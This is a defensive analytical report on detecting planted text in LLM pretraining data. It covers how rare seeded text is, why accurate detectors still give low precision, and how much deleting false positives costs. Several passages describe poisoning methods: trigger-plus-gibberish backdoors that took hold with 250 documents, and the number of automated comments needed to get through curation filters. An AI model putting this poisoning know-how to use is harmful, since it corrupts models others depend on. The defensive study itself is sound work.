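# Screening AI training text for rare planted content: base rates, false positives and cost

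## What is being screened, and how rare is planted text in it?

Screening a language model's training text means searching it for documents that somebody planted to change the model. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In pretraining, the main stage of building one, the model processes trillions of words, most of them copied from the public web, and its internal settings shift slightly at each step to improve its prediction of the next bit of text. Almost anyone can publish on the web, so almost anyone can try to plant text in this material. A developer who wants to keep planted text out needs a detector, meaning any rule or classifier that flags documents as possibly planted. Planted documents appear to be extremely rare, so most of the documents a detector flags tend to be ones that nobody planted.

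The rarity of planted text depends on the total amount of text, which can be counted in three units. A token is the piece of text a model processes at a time, on average a little shorter than an English word. A document is usually the text of one web page, without menus or code. The pretraining corpus is the whole collection of documents.

### How much text there is

Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, with 3 to 5 billion pages added each month. Developers then add hand-picked sources, such as code repositories and digitized books (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

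Developers filter the raw archive before training because most of it is repetition or junk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a dataset that began as 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and other providers. Removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model for which simple rules and an English filter cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. The model's final training mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens.

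Other open corpora are larger. FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English web text, holds more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, or about 1,000 tokens per document.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion training tokens. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a target of about 20 trillion and compares it with the 15 trillion of Meta's Llama 3. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) were trained on 32 and 33 trillion. The leading American companies don't disclose their corpora, so one can only guess at their size.

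### Who plants text, and why it isn't spam

In this report, seeded text is text that somebody places on the web to change the behaviour or beliefs of future models, and a seeder is whoever places it. The clearest example is Poison Fountain, a project that went public in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's aim from its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An insider told *The Register* that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

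A site owner sets a web server to forward page requests from AI companies' crawlers to Poison Fountain, which returns an article or a piece of code that reads normally but contains deliberate mistakes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of these responses in August 2026, nearly all of them different, and had three annotators check a sample of 322 by hand. One was a baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. The annotators found at least one false fact, misused programming function or logical error in 68% of the sample, so even a perfect fact-checker would have passed about a third of it.

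Poison Fountain is mostly the work of one developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own Reddit forum. The Pravda network is much larger. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, under the name Portal Kombat, as a coordinated system of over 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which reports blocking the network's domains from its own training data, cites investigations that counted 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. The investigators inferred that the network's main purpose was to flood training data, with little concern for human readers, whereas Poison Fountain's makers state their purpose openly. The paper also cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers, though a chatbot that searches the web can pick up a false story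 without having trained on it.

Spam, like seeded text, arrives in bulk and has a purpose, but a spammer wants clicks or a better search ranking and doesn't care whether a model learns from the page. Ordinary bad text has no aim. *FLUX* (2026) sorts the undesirable part of the web into noise, which simple rules can remove, and semantically weak content, which takes a trained classifier to remove. Seeded text need not be either. It can be fluent, tidy and on a useful subject, and its author has good reason to make it so, since a page that the filters discard has no effect on any model. Text is seeded because of its author's purpose, which a program that reads the text can at best infer.

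Crawler tarpits are a borderline case of planted text. Tools such as Nepenthes lead crawlers into an endless maze of computer-generated pages, mainly to waste their time, and any damage to a model is a side effect. The tarpits' output is still relevant to prevalence because researchers have been able to trace it.

### One page on its way into a corpus

A developer's curation pipeline is the series of programs that turns crawled pages into a corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much planted text would get through one, in an analysis called HalfLife. The analysis assumes a seeder who owns no websites, uses software to post comments on other people's pages, and can't choose which pages a crawler will visit.

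Someone can plant text in a page's comments only if the page accepts comments. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found a comment system on 3.4% of them. The planted text must also get through an extractor, a program that pulls the readable text out of the page's code and drops menus and other clutter, sometimes along with the comments. To test this step without touching live sites, the researchers replaced the real comments on archived pages with planted question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words.

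Next, heuristic rules apply crude tests to the whole document, such as whether its address is on a blocklist, how long it is, its ratio of symbols to words, and how much it repeats itself. A language filter then keeps only pages that a small classifier rates as more than 65% likely to be English. A quality classifier scores the remaining pages, with a different pass mark for each topic. Finally, deduplication removes copies. The table shows how many of a million such attempts survive each step, using the pass rates that Graf and colleagues measured.

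| Step | Share that passes | Left of 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Page accepts comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |
| Deduplication | no effect | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of what reaches them, and about 0.13% of all attempts end up in the corpus (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). Deduplication removed none of the planted comments, presumably because each was on a different page and the program compared whole documents. Deduplication usually removes a large share of documents. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a German academic corpus, it reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million.

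The 0.13% is a success rate per attempt and does not measure how much seeded text a corpus actually contains. Graf and colleagues compare it with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus and conclude that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. That conclusion holds only if a seeder tries every page in the crawl.

The 3.4% rate also applies to only one route and one pipeline. *RefinedGAW* set its extractor to leave comments out, so the same seeder would get almost nothing through there. Planted advertisements fail even in the pipeline that Graf and colleagues used, because an advertisement usually loads after the crawler makes its copy. The 3.4% may also be too high, since some sites have defences against automated posting that don't show in an archived page. On the other hand, a seeder who owns the websites, as the Pravda network does, skips the first step.

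These filters were not designed to find seeding, and they did little to separate planted comments from natural ones. Pages with their natural comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. Whether a short comment passes depends mostly on the page it appears on.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with whole documents. They ran Poison Fountain's code through the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a public code model, and 93.6% of it survived, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The survival rate for Poison Fountain's prose was 50.8% under the rules of the C4 corpus, 13.0% under FineWeb's and 0.1% under DCLM's. Most of the removals came from a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. That rule removed genuine technical documentation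 even more often, so the removals were a result of the text's format, which a seeder can change, and not evidence that the stricter pipelines had detected planted content.

### What anyone knows about prevalence

The prevalence of seeded text, or its base rate, is the share of all documents in a corpus that are seeded. The true rate is unknown because counting seeded documents requires either a reliable detector or advance knowledge of where they came from, and researchers have neither for most of the web. They do have evidence about how little seeded text would be enough to have an effect, a few counts of known sources, and some much larger figures for text that resembles seeding.

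For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable settings). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The backdoor took hold at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models, but this made no real difference. For these largest models, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

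If that holds generally, a seeder needs a fixed number of documents regardless of the corpus's size, so a sufficient dose is rarer in a bigger corpus. At the HalfLife rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes about 190,000 attempts, which automated posting can easily manage. The biggest obstacle in the table, pages without a comment box, is also the easiest to avoid. A seeder who skips those pages needs to place only about 6,300 comments, since about 4% of placed comments survive (71.9% of 5.5%).

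Few counts of planted text in the wild exist, and those are small. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving poisoned or tarpit text, and found such text from three of them. The six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from these three, 550 from two tarpits and 14 from Poison Fountain. If Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month, the 564 documents amount to roughly one page in 30 to 55 million, and Poison Fountain's 14 to less than one in a billion.

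Pages in the archive may not end up in a corpus. The same researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two 2025 crawls that had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze, and found one maze page. Its text was computer-generated nonsense that included "the Red Sox against the Dutch" and later mentioned the population of Las Vegas. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985.

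These counts are minimums, and the true numbers may be much higher. All three addresses belong to the tools' developers. Poison Fountain writes a new document for every request, so nobody can find its output by searching for known text, and the count would miss a site owner who installed it without telling anyone. The count therefore depends heavily on knowing where to look. Zhang and colleagues' count of 564 excludes another 4,353 documents in Common Crawl, nearly eight times as many, from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit. Those sites fell outside the inclusion rule because nobody had disclosed them in the Reddit posts.

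Governments publish far more text than any activist can. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the pages of FineWeb against a list of state media outlets. In the English part, the outlets' share of pages was 0.36% in 2013, peaked at 0.6% in early 2017 and had fallen to 0.19% by 2025. The share can be much larger in smaller languages, such as Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%).

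Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, matched documents by wording instead of web address. They searched the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for heavy overlap in five-word sequences with two collections of Chinese state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The study's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, gives rates of up to 24% among documents that mention certain political keywords. UC San Diego's summary of the research, *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*, reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The rest had spread to other sites, so a blocklist of official addresses would have missed them.

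Neither figure measures seeding, because state media write for people and the list that Li and colleagues used includes editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. But Waight and colleagues also found that further pretraining on the Chinese material made models more favourable to the Chinese government, an effect a seeder would want. The figures therefore give some idea of how common seeded text could be if a state seeded as heavily as it already publishes.

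The Pravda network falls somewhere in between. If all 3.6 million of its articles from 2024 had entered a corpus of 15 billion documents, they would have made up 0.024% of it, or one document in about 4,200. Nobody has established how many did enter. The rates in the evidence range from a single maze page in 443 million documents to 1.64% of Chinese text, a factor of about seven million.

### A worked corpus

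Because that range is so wide, the screening calculations need a specific example. The example, called the worked corpus, has 15 trillion tokens in 15 billion documents, 250 of them seeded. It is the size of Llama 3's corpus, which was large in 2024 and is mid-sized now, and its average document length matches that of *Essential-Web v1.0*. The smallest number of seeded documents that worked for Souly and colleagues was 250, so the example represents a seeder who places just enough text for a simple backdoor.

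The prevalence is then one in 60 million, or about 0.0000017%. That is about seven times the rate of the maze page in FineWeb, and far below any of the figures for state media. This estimate extrapolates from the experiments of Souly and colleagues, whose largest training set had 260 billion tokens, to a corpus 58 times that size. A corpus that large may require more documents, as may making a model do something subtler than produce gibberish. But even if the seeder needed a thousand times as many, or 250,000 documents, the seeded text would still be very rare, at one document in 60,000.

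## Why does an accurate detector flag mostly legitimate text?

A detector can miss a seeded document, or it can flag a legitimate one, meaning one that nobody planted. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of seeded documents that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are seeded.

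Suppose a developer runs a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% over the worked corpus of 15 billion documents, 250 of them seeded. These rates are assumptions, and this imaginary program is the worked detector in all the calculations that follow. On average it produces these results:

| | Seeded | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | about 15 million |
| Not flagged | 25 | about 14.985 billion |
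| Total | 250 | about 15 billion |

Recall uses only the seeded column, where the detector flags 225 of 250 documents. The false positive rate uses only the legitimate column, where it flags 15 million of 15 billion. Neither depends on how common seeded text is. Precision uses the top row, which combines both columns, so it depends on prevalence as well as on the detector. Here, 225 of about 15 million flags are correct, or roughly one in 67,000.

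Accuracy, the share of all documents sorted correctly, is nearly useless as a measure when planted documents are this rare. The detector in the worked example is 99.9% accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99.9999983% accurate on the same corpus, because it would miss only the 250 planted documents.

### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives precision directly from the two error rates and the prevalence. Pick a document at random. The probability that it is both seeded and flagged is the prevalence times the recall. The probability that it is both legitimate and flagged is the remaining share of the corpus times the false positive rate. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

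precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

With a prevalence of one in 60 million, the first product is 0.000000015 and the second is almost exactly 0.001. Dividing the first by their sum gives a precision of 0.0015%, the same one in 67,000.

The formula is simpler in odds, which here means the number of seeded documents for each legitimate one. Dividing the probability that a flagged document is seeded by the probability that it is legitimate gives:

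posterior odds = prior odds × (recall / false positive rate)

The prior odds are the odds before the detector runs, and the posterior odds are the odds for a flagged document. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often the detector flags a seeded document than a legitimate one. For the worked detector it is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. The prior odds are 1 to 60 million, so the posterior odds are 900 to 60 million, or about 1 to 67,000. The flag is strong evidence, since it makes a document 900 times more suspect than before, but the document started out so unlikely to be seeded that it is still almost certainly legitimate. (A second detector whose errors were independent of the first would multiply the odds again, which is the reason for searching in stages.)

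In the odds form, half of the flags are right when the likelihood ratio cancels the prior odds, which here requires a ratio of about 60 million. With 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to be 1.5 in 100 million, or 225 false flags in the whole corpus of 15 billion documents. Reaching 90% precision at the same recall would allow only 25 false flags.

Better recall barely improves precision. If the detector caught all 250 seeded documents at the same false positive rate, one in 60,000 flags would be correct, instead of one in 67,000. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would make precision ten times higher.

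Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out the same requirement for courts that try to predict which defendants will commit a violent crime while awaiting trial. If 3% of them would do so, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its "high risk" labels to be right. Existing tools have ratios of about 2 to 6, according to published evidence. Most classifiers give each case a score and flag the cases above a threshold. Pollanen rules out rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies as a fix. Rescaling makes the scores more accurate as probabilities, but it keeps the cases in the same order, so the likelihood ratio at each threshold doesn't change. Raising the threshold can increase the ratio, but it usually lowers recall.

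A likelihood ratio of 900 is high compared with those on some harder tasks. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as checkers of citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4% of those flagged by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 are bad, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but their precision was below 3% because they also flagged so many good ones. The checkers rank the same by precision at any prevalence, since the ranking depends only on their likelihood ratios. A developer can therefore use a benchmark to find the better of two detectors and still not know whether it is good enough.

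### The same detector at other prevalences

The next table keeps the worked detector and the 15 billion documents, and changes only the number that are seeded.

| Seeded documents | Prevalence | Seeded documents flagged | Legitimate documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 60 million | 225 | 15.0 million | 0.0015% |
| 250,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 225,000 | 15.0 million | 1.5% |
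| 3.6 million | 0.024% | 3.2 million | 15.0 million | 18% |
| 15 million | 0.1% | 13.5 million | 15.0 million | 47% |
| 246 million | 1.64% | 221 million | 14.8 million | 94% |

In the third row, every article that the Pravda network published in 2024 entered the corpus. The share in the fourth row is larger than the one Graf and colleagues give for Wikipedia. The share in the last row is the rate at which Waight and colleagues matched Chinese web documents to state-coordinated articles. Precision reaches 50% when about one document in 900 is seeded, because the prior odds and the likelihood ratio then multiply to 1. The worked detector is therefore very imprecise against a seeder who places just enough text for a backdoor, but quite precise against a state that floods the web.

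*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth row's problem in a working system, which uses a language model to estimate how often users of the image-sharing site Pinterest see forbidden content. When the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's detections false. If the model's recall is also 90%, the measured rate is 90% too high.

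The error is much larger for rarer content. Someone who assumed that every flag in the worked corpus was correct would conclude that 0.1% of it was seeded, about 60,000 times the true figure. The developer also could not tell from the number of flags whether the corpus contained any seeded text. A corpus with none would produce about 15,000,000 flags, and the worked corpus would produce about 15,000,225. But chance alone would change either total by several thousand, even if the detector's errors were independent of one another.

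### Why spam filters don't have this problem

Spam filters also look for unwanted text, and they work well enough for most people, partly because spam is common. The cybersecurity company Kaspersky (2026) reports that spam made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025.

If the worked detector filtered a million emails with that share of spam, it would catch about 405,000 of the 450,000 spam messages and flag about 550 of the 550,000 legitimate ones. Its precision would be 99.9%, whereas the same error rates give one correct flag in 67,000 on the worked corpus. Even malicious email, a much narrower category, is more common than seeded text. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, classed more than 5% of the messages it analysed in 2025 as malicious. At a prevalence of 5%, 98% of the worked detector's flags would still be correct.

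The error rates in the worked example are also realistic for a spam filter. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports a May 2026 test of eleven products on 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 ordinary legitimate emails. Nine of the products caught over 99% of the spam and flagged none of the legitimate emails, although 1,177 emails are too few to tell a false positive rate of zero from one of 0.1%. Another product, Rspamd Premium, caught 93% of the spam and flagged two legitimate emails (0.17%).

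At Kaspersky's level of spam, those rates would make about 99.8% of Rspamd Premium's flags correct. A detector with the same rates on the worked corpus would flag over 25 million legitimate documents, and only about one flag in 110,000 would be correct. The success of spam filters therefore doesn't show that a filter of similar quality could pick out seeded text with similar confidence.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

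Computer security researchers faced the problem of rarity long before anyone worried about training text. An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when something resembles an attack. Stefan Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful these systems can be. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging what a test result means without considering how common the condition is. The idea predates its use in security, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel for it.

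Axelsson introduces the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applies the calculation to a small office network with a few dozen users. The network's computers write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two attacks a day and ten log records per attack, so the day is treated as 100,000 events, two of which are attacks, for a prevalence of one in 50,000.

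If the system catches every attack and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day in addition to alarms for the two real attacks, so 66% of alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of attacks, the figure falls to 58%. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the same as for the detector in the worked example, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and at best 2% of alarms are correct.

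Axelsson argues that a security officer would soon stop investigating 100 alarms a day, even though one person could in principle handle that many. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson then compared the target false positive rate of one in 100,000 with the published results for real systems. A few came close, but several had rates ten to a thousand times too high.

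The worked corpus is much harder to screen, because seeded documents are 1,200 times rarer in it than attacks are in Axelsson's office. A detector that met Axelsson's target would still flag 150,000 legitimate documents, and only about one flag in 670 would be right. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more log records without a matching rise in attacks. The same may happen as training corpora grow. If 250 documents are enough for an attack on a corpus of any size, as the experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest, each doubling of the corpus halves the detector's precision.

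Security researchers have been slow to absorb the argument. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that people in the field still don't seem to understand how low a false positive rate has to be. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 leading papers and judged the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of them and partly present in others. Of the papers' authors who replied to their survey, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security research.

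The ROC curve, a popular chart, is part of the problem because it plots recall against the false positive rate and leaves out prevalence. Arp and colleagues give the example of a classifier that catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. If there are 100 harmless events for every attack, it raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches, even though its ROC curve looks excellent.

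### Fifteen million documents, or 0.1% of the corpus

Axelsson concludes that one should judge false alarms against the number of attacks one expects to find rather than the number of harmless events. That is right for an office where a person has to respond to each alarm, and for a developer who wants someone to read every flagged document. Reading time grows with the number of flags, and nearly all 15 million would waste the reader's time.

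But a developer can also delete flagged documents without reading them. The main concern is then the share of legitimate text lost, which depends only on the false positive rate. The detector in the worked example deletes 15 million legitimate documents, or about 15 billion tokens at the corpus's average length, which is 0.1% of the corpus. The share of legitimate text lost would be the same whether 15 million documents contained planted content or none did, so rarity lowers the detector's precision without increasing this loss.

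Better precision would help this developer little. Raising it from one in 67,000 to one in two, at the same recall, would take a far better detector than any in the studies above, and would save only the 0.1% of the corpus that the detector in the worked example discards. That detector already removes 225 of the 250 seeded documents, leaving 25, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

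If a developer deletes flagged documents without reading them, a high false positive rate removes a lot of legitimate text. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for poisoned examples among the image-text pairs used to train models that handle both. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. At those rates, a filter for web text would delete 810 million legitimate documents from the worked corpus to catch 246 seeded ones. It would catch 21 more seeded documents than the worked detector, but delete 54 times as much legitimate text.

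TraceGuard also removed clean examples from collections that contained no poison. The share of clean text it removes may differ between collections, because it sets a separate removal threshold for each one. Even with a fixed threshold, a false positive rate is an average over the whole corpus. A detector that deletes 0.1% of all documents could delete a much larger share of those on one subject or in one language, if legitimate text of that kind resembles what the detector is built to flag.

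## How much does a model lose when legitimate text is thrown away?

The detector in the worked example deletes 0.1% of the legitimate text in the corpus, or about 15 billion tokens. Whether that is a lot depends on how much text developers already discard for other reasons, and on which documents make up the 0.1%.

### What curation already discards

The worked detector would delete 0.1% of a corpus, which is tiny next to what ordinary curation removes. FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational, contains 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens that FineWeb held at the time. The classifier therefore discarded about 91% of the text, more than 900 times the detector's share. Developers accept losses like this because a model often learns more from a smaller amount of better text.

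When Nvidia's researchers released Nemotron-CC, a rival to FineWeb-Edu, in 2024, they argued that removing 90% of the data hurts long training runs. A model that trains on 15 trillion tokens would have to train on FineWeb-Edu between eleven and twelve times, and it learns less from each repetition.

Discarded text can also be useful for training. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a private web corpus at Amazon that a set of classifiers had sorted into 200 quality levels. Production training mostly uses the top level. The researchers selected pages from the next nine levels, using properties that a single quality score tends to miss, such as whether the information would stay useful for years. Models trained on the best selection beat models trained on the top level by 6.7% on reasoning and 13.7% on coding, measured by how well they predicted the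 right answers. The training runs were short, at most 57 billion tokens, but the results suggest that a low quality score is weak evidence that a document should be discarded.

Heavy quality filtering doesn't reliably remove harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a quality classifier that kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A developer therefore can't assume that a strict quality filter will also remove planted text.

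The effect of losing another 0.1% of the text depends on whether the developer has text to spare. If it has more usable text than it plans to train on, another document replaces each deleted one, and the loss is the difference in value between the two, which is close to nothing. If the run needs all the available text, the model has to reread some text to fill the gap. For the worked corpus, that means 15 billion repeated tokens in a run of 15 trillion. Two of the experiments below removed more than 8% of the training text and filled the gap with repeated text, and average scores fell by about a point or less.

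The largest runs need more text than the open corpora hold. DeepSeek-V4's 32 and 33 trillion training tokens exceed the 24 trillion of *Essential-Web v1.0*. Even when text is scarce, though, losing 0.1% of it is a small loss. Scarcity is a more serious problem in small pools, such as a language with few web pages or a subject that few people write about, because there may be nothing comparable to replace a deleted document.

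### Experiments that removed far too much

An experiment that removed a random 0.1% of the training text would probably show no effect, since chance alone can make two training runs differ by more than the removal would. Several groups have removed much more, usually to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject, and then checked what else the model had lost.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted downloadable models that would know little about biological weapons even after someone modified them. They preferred losing harmless text to missing harmful text. Their simplest filter dropped every document that contained two or more of 6,178 technical terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which could restore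 them. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, repeating a little text for the filtered models so that all of them got the same amount.

| Test (% correct) | No filter | Keyword filter | Keywords, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 44.92 | 43.21 | 43.91 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.44 | 75.73 | 78.35 |
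| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.08 | 47.29 | 51.81 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.41 |
| Average of the four | 56.05 | 55.53 | 57.37 |
| Biological-weapons proxy questions, without answer choices | 36.34 | 24.44 | 25.74 |

The keyword filter lowered the model's scores by half a point on average. The largest drop was 1.7 points on MMLU, which includes questions on biology and virology, so part of that drop may be an intended effect of the filter. Meanwhile, the model's score on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

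The last column gives a reason not to read much into the half-point loss. The model with the gentler filter scored higher on average than the model with no filter, mainly because it gained almost five points on LAMBADA. It's hard to see why removing pages about viruses would make a model better at guessing how a passage ends. The gain is more likely due to chance differences between runs, and if those can be that large, this experiment is too noisy to distinguish a half-point loss from none.

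Most of what the keyword filter removed was probably harmless. At a stricter setting, the classifier removed only the documents it flagged with the highest confidence, which made up 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If that figure is closer to the true share of harmful documents, nearly nine in ten of the keyword filter's deletions were unnecessary. The model's general abilities stayed more or less intact despite those deletions.

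Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, got a similar result when they removed text about AI instead. They started from the same unfiltered model and data as O'Brien and colleagues. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining text. After the models were trained to follow instructions, the average over seven benchmarks was 0.48, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model. The biggest fall, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of how well a model handles the letters within words. The runs were too expensive to repeat, so the researchers could not check how much of these differences was due to chance.

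### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on FineWeb-Edu and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, the most closely related subject. In one set of runs, they removed between 3% and 50% of tokens when training models with 521 million parameters. Harsher filters made the models worse at everything, especially medicine. Rathi and Radford argue that a larger model can better tolerate a harsh filter because it can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text.

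The main comparison was between filtering out whole documents and filtering individual tokens. A token filter scores every token in its context and acts only on the ones it marks as medical. It can replace them with a placeholder, or it can let the model read them without learning to predict them. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, models trained with a token filter kept more of their knowledge of biology than models trained with a document filter.

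Unwanted text often sits in a document about something else. One passage in Rathi and Radford's training data for the filter describes a greenhouse that uses little water, and mentions in passing that a sterile growing environment avoids *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter must keep or remove the whole page, but a token filter can remove just the remark about bacteria.

The largest token-filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities.

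Some seeded text arrives inside legitimate pages, so a filter could cut the suspicious passage and keep the rest. The planted comments that Graf and colleagues used were about 37 words long, or roughly 50 tokens, while the average document in the worked corpus has 1,000 tokens. If the worked detector could locate the suspicious passage in each page it flags, cutting only those 50 or so tokens would reduce the legitimate text lost to its 15 million false positives from 15 billion tokens to 750 million.

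A 1,000-token page contains twenty 50-token passages, so a detector that checks each passage separately has twenty chances to raise a false alarm. To keep false flags at 15 million, its error rate per passage would have to be about a twentieth of 0.1%, or 0.005%. Cutting passages also has no advantage over discarding the whole document when all of it is seeded, as with the pages that Poison Fountain serves.

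### When most of the deleted documents are innocent

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) set a filter to miss almost nothing. They used Rathi and Radford's task, with models of up to about a billion parameters. A classifier ranked documents by how medical they were, and the highest-ranked were removed until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone. On labelled test documents, this cutoff caught 99% of the medical ones with a precision of 0.45, so more than half of the documents it flagged were not medical. The threshold that best balanced precision against recall would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

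DETER's method filters the training text and also trains the model against some of the removed text, but the paper also reports results for models that had only the filtering. Compared with unfiltered models of the same size, their prediction error changed as follows.

| What the model had to predict | Change in error, over four model sizes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text that passed the filter | −0.03 to −0.02 |
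| Answers to general exam questions | −0.10 to +0.03 |
| Answers to biology questions | +0.30 to +0.49 |
| Answers to medical questions | +1.24 to +1.39 |

The filtered models improved slightly on ordinary text, as expected, since they had trained on nothing else. General knowledge hardly changed, even though filtering had removed a fifth of the corpus. Biology wasn't a target for removal, but the damage to it was between a quarter and a little over a third of the damage to medicine. Even a perfect filter would have caused some of this, because medical pages also teach biology. Still, the filter's imprecision harmed some areas of knowledge more than others.

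Glarou and Jaggi set a much stricter threshold for training the model against a document than for deleting it, because wrongly training against a document does more harm than wrongly deleting it. They use the same classifier for both, but train against only the documents that make up the top 5% of tokens, where precision is 0.94 and recall falls to 0.51.

The filter's precision is 0.45 in DETER because medical documents are common there, and it would be far lower for rare seeded text. If a filter removes 20% of a corpus with that precision and catches 99% of its targets, the targets must make up about 9% of the corpus, or one document in eleven. (This is a rough figure, because it treats shares of tokens and shares of documents as interchangeable.) The false positive rate is then about 12% and the likelihood ratio about 8, compared with 900 for the worked detector. On the worked corpus, such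 a filter would delete about 1.8 billion legitimate documents to catch 248 seeded ones.

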